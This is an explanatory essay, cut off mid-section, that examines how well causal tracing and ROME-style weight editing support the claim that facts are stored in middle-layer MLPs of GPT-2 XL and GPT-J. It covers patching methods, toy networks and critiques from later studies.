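# Causal tracing and the localisation of facts in language models: how well the evidence holds up

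## What is causal tracing, and what was it said to find?

Causal tracing is a method for finding which internal states of a language model matter when it completes a factual sentence. The experimenter corrupts the input until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original internal states one part at a time and notes which ones bring the answer back. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and applied it to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a small region in the middle layers, at the last piece of the name of the sentence's subject, was especially effective at bringing the answer back. The team then changed single facts by rewriting weights in that region, and took the success of those edits as confirmation that the model stores facts there. Researchers have since disputed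 how far the tracing result supports that conclusion.

### Tokens, layers and facts

A transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most language models since, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The Space Needle" becomes "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). After the last layer, it converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

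Each layer contains two modules. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP, or feed-forward module, processes each token position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector it works on; the layer adds their outputs to it. If h(i, l) is the vector at token i after layer l (its hidden state), then

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the output of attention and m the output of the MLP. The running sum is known as the residual stream, a view of the transformer that researchers usually credit to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It matters for tracing because every module's contribution is a separate vector, which an experimenter can lift out of one run and put into another. It also matters that a GPT-style model lets each position draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The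 token "le" is therefore the first place where the whole name "The Space Needle" can be available.

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle). The prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the model counts as knowing the fact if it continues with the object. This notion of knowledge is narrow and directional. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" behave as two separate associations, so changing both takes two edits.

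### The three runs

Tracing compares three runs of the model on one prompt.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state, attention output and MLP output.

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer, then runs the model as usual. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model receives a clear question about a garbled name and usually answers wrongly.

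The patched run starts from the same noised embeddings, but the experimenter replaces the state at one token and one layer with the state saved from the clean run. The model then computes all later states from this mix of clean and corrupted states, with no further intervention. If it gives the right answer again while most of the other states are still corrupted, the restored state carried something that the answer depends on.

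Swapping activations between runs in this way is a general technique called activation patching; causal tracing is the form that corrupts the subject with noise and restores clean states. Its formulas come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate variable. Write P_clean, P_corrupted and P_patched for the probability of the correct object in the three runs. Then

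total effect = P_clean − P_corrupted

indirect effect = P_patched − P_corrupted

The total effect measures how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect, or tracing effect, measures how much of that lost probability one restored state brings back. Averaging over many prompts gives the average total effect (ATE) and, for each combination of token and layer, the average indirect effect (AIE). A heat map shows the indirect effects, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. The cells do not add up to the total effect, because restoring a token's state at layer 15 also changes its state at layer 16 and everything downstream. Neighbouring cells therefore largely measure the same recovery.

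### One cell of the map

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. In the clean run, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the four subject tokens lowers this to 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922. The prompt has nine tokens, so the grid of tokens and layers has 9 × 28 = 252 cells.

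Their map shows MLP outputs, restored over a window of ten adjacent layers. A window centred on layer l runs from l−4 to l+5 in the convention of Meng and colleagues. To fill the cell for the token "le" at layer 6, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the MLP outputs at "le" in layers 2 to 11.
2. Start a new run with noise on "The", "Space", "Need" and "le".
3. When the computation reaches layers 2 to 11, replace the MLP output at "le" in each of them with the saved one, and compute everything else as usual.
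4. Read off the probability of "Seattle" and subtract 0.001.

Suppose the patched run gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.401. The cell would then hold 0.400. Hase and colleagues mostly use a fractional version, which divides this value by the total effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In this example, the fraction would be 0.400 / 0.922, or about 0.43.

Restoring an MLP output is a weaker intervention than restoring a hidden state, because it replaces only what one layer adds to a stream that still carries the noise. Restoring a hidden state replaces everything the stream has accumulated at that token up to that layer. Maps for hidden states therefore usually show the effect of restoring a single layer, while maps for modules show the effect of restoring ten.

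*Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), a programming notebook that replicates the first example of the 2022 study, traces "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.976 in the clean run and 0.026 in the corrupted run, where the two most likely continuations are "Los" and "San", each at about 0.03, and Toronto, Chicago and Houston come just behind Seattle. The noise removed the identity of the landmark, but the model could still predict a North American city from the rest of the prompt. This kind of trace therefore tests for states that carry information specific to the subject, and is much less sensitive to whatever the model infers from the relation alone.

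### What the maps of GPT-2 XL looked like

The 2022 study averages results over 1,000 facts because single examples can mislead. To choose these facts, according to the study's preprint, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue factual prompts and kept the texts in which the model named the correct object before any other capitalised word. They then used the text before the object as the prompt. They ran each prompt with ten different draws of noise, which had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings.

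On these prompts the correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The model was thus far more confident about the Space Needle, at over 90%, than about the typical fact in the sample.

The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states had strong effects in two areas of the heat map. One, which Meng and colleagues called the late site, was in the last layers at the final token of the prompt. This was expected because the model reads its prediction from the final token, so restoring the last state there brings the answer back by construction. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token (the "le" of "Needle"), well before the end of the prompt. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half of the total effect.

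Meng and colleagues then tested whether the MLP or attention modules were responsible. Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, which they took as a sign that the decisive information builds up across layers, so they restored windows of ten layers instead. At the last subject token, restoring MLP windows raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention windows. At the final token, attention had the larger effect, and the strongest window, centred on layer 32, raised the probability from 8.47% to 16.5%.

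These are averages at fixed places on the grid, and results for individual facts varied around them. When Meng and colleagues picked the best MLP window separately for each text, the probability of the answer rose to 23.6% on average, against 15.0% for the best fixed position. Some of that gap comes from picking the maximum of many cells, but some is real variation. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", it was "Mitsubishi", and restoring "Electric" did little. In a low-confidence case about a pianist, no MLP window inside the name mattered much, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing". Meng and colleagues presented these cases as departures from a common pattern, which they also saw in four other GPT-style models, with peaks at different layers.

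### The severing test

If restoring a hidden state at the early site has a large effect, the MLPs there may be important to the prediction, or the state may merely be passing through on its way to attention. Meng and colleagues designed a further experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

They first recorded what each MLP produced at the last subject token in the corrupted run. Then they repeated the patched runs, restoring one clean hidden state at that token while freezing the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. The restored state could still travel up the residual stream and into attention, but it could no longer change what the later MLPs at that token produced. The difference in recovery between the runs with and without frozen MLPs measures how much of the recovery depends on MLP computation after the restored layer.

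With the MLPs severed, restoring the state at the lowest layers lost its effect, but severing made little difference at higher layers. When they severed the attention modules instead, no such transition appeared. They took this to mean that the middle MLPs still have to process the state at a low layer, whereas the state at a higher layer already contains the result. This is the most specific of the tracing evidence, because it bears on what kind of computation happens at a place on the grid, not just whether that place matters. However, the result is an average, and the preprint includes individual traces in which the last subject token has only a weak effect even with the MLPs intact, leaving little for severing to remove.

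### From activations to weights

Everything so far concerns activations, which exist only while the model processes a particular prompt. A stored fact has to be in the weights, which stay the same from prompt to prompt, so inferring where a fact is stored from results about activations requires a further argument.

The argument is roughly that an MLP's output depends only on its input and its weights. If the input at the last subject token identifies the Space Needle, and the output carries the property of being in Seattle, then the link between the two must come from the weights. The severing test suggests that something like this happens in the middle layers, though a state can carry information that the nearby weights don't store.

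Meng and colleagues had a ready-made theory of how an MLP might hold such links. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had noticed that an MLP has almost the same form as a lookup table:

MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The rows of K are keys. Each neuron compares the input x with its own key, and the nonlinear function f turns the match into a coefficient. The rows of V are values, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by their coefficients. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys and retrieved the 25 passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as passages ending in "substitutes" in a low layer or about television shows in a high one. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that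 followed its key's strongest passage in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% by chance.

That is good evidence that MLP neurons respond to patterns and push the output in related directions, but not yet evidence about facts like the location of the Space Needle, because the patterns were phrases and topics. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates hundreds of these memories per layer, and that the layer's combined prediction differs from every individual memory's prediction in at least 68% of cases.

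Meng and colleagues kept the idea but redefined a key as the whole pattern of activation across the MLP's hidden layer. The MLP's second weight matrix, W, maps that key to a value. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) write in *KnowledgeDebugger* that an MLP has as many keys as neurons on the per-neuron view, but infinitely many on the per-layer view. On this second view, a fact is one of many associations that share a single matrix. For the Space Needle, the key would represent the subject, and the value would hold what the model associates with it.

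From this, Meng and colleagues proposed the localised factual association hypothesis, which places factual associations in middle-layer MLPs during the processing of the subject's last token. At that token, the MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and output properties of it. These outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention at higher layers copies their sum to the final token. Meng and colleagues also made a conjecture that readers often overlook, that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

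### The ROME update

If W works as a memory, it should be possible to write a new entry into it. Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, does this with a formula. Let the columns of a matrix K now stand for all the keys already in the memory, and let the columns of V stand for their values. Assume that training left W as the best least-squares solution of WK ≈ V. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but maps one new key k∗ exactly to one new value v∗. The solution is

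Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

- k∗ stands for the subject. To get it, Meng and colleagues run the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name, read the MLP's hidden activation at the last subject token, and average.
- v∗ stands for the new property. They find it by gradient descent, searching for the output vector which, if the MLP produced it at the last subject token, would make the model predict the new object. A second term in the objective penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle does not turn into some other kind of thing.
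- C = KKᵀ records which directions the existing keys occupy. Nobody has the list of keys that training used, so they estimate C from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text.
- Λ points along v∗ − Wk∗, the gap between the wanted output and the current one, scaled so that the edit closes the gap exactly.

Multiplying Ŵ by k∗ gives Wk∗ + (v∗ − Wk∗) = v∗, as required. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number k∗ᵀC⁻¹k, which measures how much k overlaps with k∗ when directions common among keys are given less weight. The output for a subject with an unrelated key should therefore barely change. The correction is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector.

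In GPT-2 XL they applied the update at layer 18. They chose that layer because the MLP effects in the trace centre on it and because the switch from input to output in the severing test occurs at about the same depth.

### CounterFact and the edit results

To test the edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each specifying a false object to replace a true one. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. They used false objects because the model initially gives them low probability, so an edit must change the model's predictions to succeed. Each record includes two paraphrases of the prompt, to test whether the edit still works when the prompt is reworded. It also includes ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the true object (here, other organisations based in Ankara), to test whether the edit affects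 them too. A good edit makes the false object more likely than the true one on the original prompt and its paraphrases, while the true object remains more likely on the neighbourhood prompts.

The table below shows the percentages of prompts that produced the intended result on 7,500 of these records. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Method on GPT-2 XL | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Combined |
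| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND (a trained editing network) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

All but one of the rival methods succeeded on the original prompt, but they either failed on paraphrases or also changed answers about neighbouring subjects. The exception, which edits individual "knowledge neurons", rarely worked even on the original prompt. Both problems were small with ROME. Its results on GPT-J were similar, with a combined score of 91.5.

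ROME's high scores show that it is a good editor, but two other experiments support the tracing result more directly. In the first, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, in the middle of the early site. In the second, they fine-tuned the attention weights at layer 33, near the centre of the late site, without changing the MLPs. The model then reproduced the new sentence when prompted but did not generalise to other wordings. After an attention edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model's output still described the tower as a symbol of France, whereas after the ROME edit it described the tower as the symbol of Rome. In the sweep over layers, tracing and editing agree on average, but when Hase and colleagues compared the two fact by fact, they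 found almost no relation.

### What the authors claimed, and what others made of it

In the 2022 study, Meng and colleagues make stronger claims from editing than from tracing. From the traces, they conclude that middle-layer MLPs have a decisive role in recall, and they hypothesise that facts are stored there. They write only after the edits that they seem to have an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*". They also note that they studied one kind of association, and not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Their terms became a little more careful between the first version of the preprint, which has a "localized knowledge hypothesis", and the published paper, which refers to factual associations. On the project's web page, they are blunter and list as a finding that factual associations can be localised to the parameters of MLP modules.

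Within months, the team repeated the severing test on GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) and found that the gap between intact and severed runs closes only after layer 8. They took layers 3 to 8 as jointly responsible. Since the residual stream is a sum, the MLP in each of these layers can contribute a share of the recalled property, and their new method, MEMIT, spreads an edit over all six. When 10,000 facts were edited in GPT-J, MEMIT, which edited them all at once, got 96.7% right, while ROME, which edited them one at a time, got 21.0%. None of this contradicts the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact, but the team's claim is now about a range of layers rather than a single layer.

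Later writers often dropped the hedges. Arora introduces tracing as a method for "locating where facts are stored in transformer LMs". *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes ROME and its successors as relying on tracing "to locate facts within the parameters", although tracing does not act on parameters. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) bases its conjecture about why repeated single-layer edits destabilise a model on the premise that a model stores a fact within multiple layers, citing both papers by Meng and colleagues. The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome*, however, describes the ROME intervention as more finicky than it looks and warns that readers could infer too much from the paper.

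The stronger reading still appears in current tools. Benz and colleagues include a causal trace in their software to localise knowledge in the weights and so choose a layer to edit, though they also question how stable its results are. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edit facts in Google's Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT rather than ROME because earlier work reports that factual associations are spread over several layers.

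## What does a bright area on the heat map prove?

A large tracing effect directly shows only that restoring an activation makes the right answer more likely. Meng and colleagues attributed the effect to fact storage, but other explanations fit the same measurement, and storage can't explain the effect in two corners of the heat map.

When a prompt's subject is a single token, such as "France", restoring its embedding before the first layer undoes the corruption completely. That cell therefore shows full recovery, even though the embedding only has to identify the country. Restoring the final layer's state at the last token also gives full recovery, because the model computes its prediction from that state. The state contains the answer, but the recovery doesn't show where the model retrieved it. The dispute is about how to interpret the cells between these two.

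### Four explanations of one measurement

A bright cell may mark where the fact is stored, with the MLP's weights turning the identity of the Space Needle into the property of being in Seattle. It may instead mark a place that passes on a property retrieved earlier in the network. The restored state may also only identify the subject, so that later components can look the property up. Finally, restoring the state may help by removing the noised activation. If that activation was pushing the model towards wrong answers, overwriting it with any harmless activation would recover some of the right answer's probability.

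| Explanation | What should also be true |
| --- | --- |
| Store | The property is missing from the module's input and present in its output. Damaging the module's response to this subject loses facts about this subject and few others. |
| Relay | The property is already in the input. Disabling the earlier source in a clean run loses the answer, and damaging the relay loses facts about many subjects. |
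| Identification | The state doesn't yet contain the property. Recovery disappears if later components can't do their lookup. |
| Displacement | A neutral activation, such as an average over many prompts, helps about as much as the clean one. |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and different cells of the same map may have different explanations. The severing test is relevant to identification because it suggests that states at low layers still depend on the MLPs above them, while states at higher layers don't.

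The overall shape of a map is weak evidence for storage, because the same shape appears when there is no stored fact to recall. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched activations in OLMo-2-13B, an open model, on texts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". The correct next word is already in the prompt, so the model only has to carry it forward. The position at which a patch changed the answer still moved from the subject in early layers to the final token in late ones. We should expect an early site and a late site whenever information from one token determines the prediction at another. The case for storage therefore has to depend on more specific findings in GPT-2 XL that this experiment didn't test, such as the advantage of MLP windows over attention windows at the last subject token.

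Some separate evidence suggests that the early state identifies the entity. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested four open models on eight kinds of fill-in-the-blank prompts, from capital cities to plurals. Patching at the entity's own token showed that information about the entity was available there early but reached the final token only late. When the final token's state was replaced instead, the relation began to control the answer 10 to 16 tested layers before the entity did. An early effect at the name could therefore come from a state that identifies the entity but doesn't influence the answer until much later.

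*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses an idealised network in which components add their outputs to the residual stream and a linear function of the stream gives the decision. In this network, restoring a component changes the score by its clean contribution minus its corrupted one. Displacement occurs, for example, if a module contributes 0 to the score for "Seattle" in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Restoring the module raises the score by 3, although it never supported the right answer. Deleting its output from the corrupted run would raise the score by the same amount.

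A restored state can also cue retrieval without containing the fact itself. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) trained models on facts written as statements, then asked for the same facts in list form. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in list form for 60.3% of the facts it could complete as statements. Patching in a final-token state from a sentence ending in "is" raised this to at least 98.9% at every layer tested (0 to 6). The result was almost the same whether that sentence was about the same fact, a different fact or no entity at all. Patching in a random vector of the same size gave 0%.

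A state from a sentence without an entity can't have contained the fact, so it must have caused the network to retrieve something held elsewhere. A random vector didn't have this effect, which suggests that displacing the old state wasn't enough. The experiment patched the answer position in models trained for the purpose, so it doesn't explain the early site in GPT-2 XL. But it does show that a state can restore a fact without containing it.

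### Restoring and removing

Causal tracing only restores clean activations to a corrupted run. The opposite experiment inserts corrupted activations into a clean run, one at a time, to find which ones break the answer. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the first method denoising and the second noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

Restoring one component, while everything else the corruption damaged stays damaged, tests whether that component is sufficient to bring back the answer. To test whether a component is necessary, it is removed from an otherwise intact model. If the answer disappears, the model couldn't produce it without that component on that prompt.

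A bright area shows that restoring a state is enough to recover the answer, given the information that the corruption left intact. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond to the difference between the two people. It misses any component that makes the answer a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. For the same reason, the Space Needle trace misses any component that uses the intact words to infer that the answer is a city.

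Restoring a component and getting the answer back does not show that the component is the mechanism, though many readers infer this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that calling it the mechanism adds the claims that the behaviour needs the component and that no other route would produce it. Patching in one direction supports neither claim. They require more than a change in the average to show necessity, because necessity concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt, and such a claim has to specify what stays fixed when the component is removed. They treat testing in both directions as a practical step towards meeting this requirement. In a pilot annotation of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They attribute this more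 to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

### Three small networks

Small networks with known wiring show how much the results of the two tests can differ. In each network, the score is the logit for "Seattle" minus the logit for "Toronto". If those are the only two answers, the probability of "Seattle" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Removing a part means replacing its output in a clean run with its output from the corrupted run.

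In a model with **a store followed by a relay**, the store outputs 8 when the name is clean and −4 when it is garbled. The relay copies the store's output, and the copy is the score. In the corrupted run the score is −4, which gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.02. Restoring the store makes the relay copy an 8, so the probability returns to 1.00. Restoring only the relay also returns the probability to 1.00, because the relay then outputs 8 and the store's −4 no longer affects the score.

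Both cells are equally bright, although the relay's weights contain nothing about Seattle. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that, generally, a clean activation from a late layer was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so restoring it also restores the results of that earlier computation. Removing components doesn't tell the two apart here either, because the answer is lost whichever one is removed.

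In this example, two redundant stores each contribute 4 to a score when the name is clean and −2 when it is garbled. (The numbers are from a construction by Khemais, multiplied by four.) The total is 8 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Restoring one store in the corrupted run raises the score to 4 − 2 = 2, and the right answer returns with a probability of 0.88. Removing one store from the clean run also gives 2, so the right answer stays. An experimenter who only restores will therefore find two places that are each sufficient, while one who only removes will conclude that neither matters much.

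Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several simultaneous causes, each sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the standard example of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at the same bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. In a variant, the second cause acts only if the first fails, and removing components one at a time finds the main cause but misses the backup. Mueller recommends both removing components and injecting them. He noted that, as of 2024, nobody had shown fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model, where contributions usually add up and each has some detectable effect.

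**Two jointly needed parts.** This example uses the same two parts but subtracts 4 from the total, as if the rest of the prompt favoured "Toronto". The clean score is 4 and the corrupted score is −8. Restoring one part in the corrupted run gives 4 − 2 − 4 = −2, so the answer stays wrong. Removing one part from the clean run also gives −2, so the answer becomes wrong. In this case, only removing parts shows that both matter.

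| Network | Clean run | Corrupted run | One part restored | One part removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store followed by relay | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Two redundant stores | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Two jointly needed parts | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

(All values are probabilities of "Seattle".)

The last two columns agree in the lower rows because, with two parallel parts, restoring one and removing the other produce the same run, in which one part is clean and one is corrupted. The experiments differ only in the run they compare it with. The redundant network and the jointly dependent one differ only by a constant of 4, so whether two parts look redundant can depend on how strongly the rest of the prompt favours the answer, which varies from fact to fact. Restoring one part recovers half of the gap in both networks when the gap is measured on the score instead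 of the probability, so some of the contrast comes from the choice of measure.

A heat map is hardest to interpret when the wirings are combined, so that a relay adds up the outputs of the two jointly needed parts. Restoring either part alone leaves the answer wrong, while restoring the relay brings back the full clean score, so the one bright cell marks the relay, the only component of the three that stores nothing.

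Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring components one at a time identifies only the neuron, while removing them one at a time also identifies the head and the embeddings of both words.

A dark cell therefore doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists further reasons why restoring a component that matters may have no effect. Its clean value may not fit the corrupted context around it, or the behaviour may depend on a pattern spread over several activations. If several parts are needed together, that could also explain why restoring single MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL had so little effect when restoring windows of ten had a clear one.

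None of this shows which wiring a real model uses, but Khemais found one of the patterns in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Patching a single site in that model overshot the target output, yet ablating the same site in the weights left most of the answers correct.

### From one prompt to the weights

An MLP's output can carry a property that its weights didn't supply, because the MLP may only be relaying what was already in its input. The size of a tracing effect doesn't show whether the property came from the weights or the input.

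Suppose the toy store has two entries, one linking the Space Needle to Seattle and one linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris. Deleting the first entry loses only the Space Needle fact, while deleting the relay's copying weight loses both. Both deletions remove the answer to the Space Needle prompt, so you need the Eiffel Tower prompt to tell them apart.

Khemais proves a version of this for real architectures. Removing a direction from one component's output weights has exactly the same effect on a given prompt as removing it from that component's output during the run. But the change to the activation affects only that run, while the change to the weights applies to every prompt. A claim that the weights store a fact implies that they produce the property whenever the model recognises the subject, and tracing one prompt tests only one such case.

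Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to test the weights directly. They took pairs of models with the same architecture, a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. They copied the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model, kept the prompt fixed, and measured how much of an internal signal for the instruction this restored. For comparison, they repeated the test, copying the component's activation instead of its weights.

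When Llama-3.2-3B had to answer in English capital letters, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them. Weight patching mostly picked out neurons in the shallow layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Sun and colleagues then traced the inputs to the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. On average, 51% of the neurons they found were also on the weight-patching list. Over six tasks, the figure was 35%. They interpret this to mean that the shallow neurons write the signal and the heads gather and route it.

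This is the best direct evidence so far that the two kinds of patching can point to different places, but it comes from a test of instruction following, which is a different task from recalling a fact such as where the Space Needle is. The comparison also isn't quite even. For attention heads, the experiment copied only the query and output weights, not the keys or values, which may have made the heads look less important. A matching test for facts would need two versions of a model, only one of which has learned the fact.

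### Three kinds of localisation

"The fact is located in the middle-layer MLPs" can mean at least three things, each with its own standard of evidence.

| Kind of localisation | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representational | The fact can be read off a small set of activations. | A readout that predicts the answer on unseen examples, and does better than readouts from other sets of the same size. |
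| Causal | Intervening on a small set of components changes whether the model expresses the fact. | An intervention of a stated type that shows sufficiency, necessity or both, without damaging the model in general. |
| Editable | Updating a small region of the weights changes the fact. | An edit that carries over to paraphrases and spares other facts. To favour one region, the same method also has to do worse elsewhere with the same budget. |

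Causal tracing provides evidence for the sufficiency half of causal localisation, but not the necessity half. ROME provides evidence for editable localisation. Together they don't establish where a fact is stored, and none of these three claims (causal localisation, editable localisation and storage) follows from another.

A readout trained on activations can pick up information that the model never uses, so a fact may be readable where it has no causal role. This is the standard objection to probing. A state can also have a causal role without the fact being readable from it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the entity-free state restored facts it couldn't have contained.

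Causal and editable localisation also differ in the toy networks. The relay has as large a tracing effect as the store, but rewriting its copying weight would change the answer for every landmark. If we add a module that contributes 0 in both the clean and the corrupted run, it plays no part in recalling the fact and its tracing effect is 0. An editor can still rewrite its weights so that it contributes −10 whenever the subject is the Space Needle. The score then drops from 8 to −2 and the network answers "Toronto", while other landmarks keep their cities. Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation for GPT-J, where they found edit success to be almost unrelated to tracing effects. They suggest that a change at one layer can override information that the model accumulates at others, so many layers could store a fact even if only some happen to.

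Being able to read a fact from one part of a network also doesn't guarantee that you can change the fact by editing that part, or vice versa. In the network with two redundant stores, an experimenter can read the fact from either store, but wiping one leaves the probability of "Seattle" at 0.98. Editing the silent module worked even though it had previously held nothing that a readout could find.

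### What survives on a narrow reading

Hase and colleagues still defend tracing as a measurement. They argue that it shows where a model's representations carry factual information during a forward pass. This localisation can be correct even if it is a poor guide to where best to intervene to change that information.

That defence seems right to me in substance, but the phrase "factual information" is slightly too strong, because a state can bring back the answer by identifying the subject or by replacing a harmful activation.

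It is safer to say that tracing finds where the network holds information that distinguishes this subject from a garbled version of it, in a form that later layers can turn into the answer.

An intervention changes the model's computation, so a tracing effect can't be a mere correlation, as a probing result can. The early site in GPT-2 XL also counts against at least one simple account of recall, in which the model combines "Space", "Need" and "le" only at the prompt's final token. If the model worked that way, restoring one state at "le" would do little. On average, restoring one state at the subject's last token recovered almost half of the lost probability.

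## Does the map change with the corruption, the measure or the window?

In GPT-2 XL, the map changes with all three. Meng and colleagues found the early site using noise as the corruption, probability as the measure and, for the MLP result, windows of ten layers. Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed each of these choices in turn in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the first systematic study of the question, which covered five tasks, including factual recall, and models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their GPT-2 XL results, the choices Meng and colleagues had made mostly favoured a sharp early site.

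### Noise or a different subject

Token replacement avoids noise. The experimenter swaps the subject for another of the same kind and token length, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" becomes a prompt about Kinkakuji Temple. The corrupted run is then an ordinary run on a different fact, and the experimenter looks for activations from the original run that, when restored, change the answer from "Kyoto" back to "Paris".

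Suitable pairs are hard to find because the two prompts must align token by token. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs from the prompts of Meng and colleagues and used each pair in both directions. GPT-2 XL gives the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, against 27.0% in the original sample, so the set leans towards facts the model predicts with higher confidence. Zhang and Nanda applied both corruptions and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five layers.

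Zhang and Nanda found that the effect in GPT-2 XL peaks clearly around layer 16 under Gaussian noising but hardly peaks at all under token replacement, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noising as under token replacement. The smaller GPT-2 large showed the same gap between the corruptions. Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers because the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output on any task.

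The peak may be higher under noise than under token replacement for two reasons. Restoring an MLP output also removes a harmful noised one, which would exaggerate the peak. Token replacement is also a narrower test. The Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are both landmarks, so swapping one for the other barely changes an MLP output that only marks the subject as a landmark, and restoring that output does little. Noise destroys this information too, so some of the extra height may come from recovering what kind of thing the subject is. The comparison can't separate these two effects.

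Zhang and Nanda think noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but they say they do not claim that the noised results are "illusory or overly inflated". *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), which replaces noise with swaps of words and images in vision-language models, cites them for the stronger claim that recent work has shown that noise can produce illusory results.

They also found the opposite effect when GPT-J did addition and subtraction. Restoring single MLPs at the final token gave a peak up to four times sharper under token replacement than under noising. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same results. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the factual prompts, so experimenters have no simple correction to apply to old noised maps.

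### What noise does to the rest of the network

The standard noise is large compared with the differences between real tokens. Suppose real token embeddings vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ in each dimension. Replacing a token with an unrelated one then moves the embedding by about √2σ ≈ 1.4σ per dimension, while the noise moves it by 3σ. The noised embedding ends up about √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.2 times as far from the average as a real token's embedding. Such inputs did not occur in training, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that this explains part of the gap between the corruptions.

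Their evidence comes from a different task, in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, the model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work by Wang and colleagues had identified the attention heads responsible:

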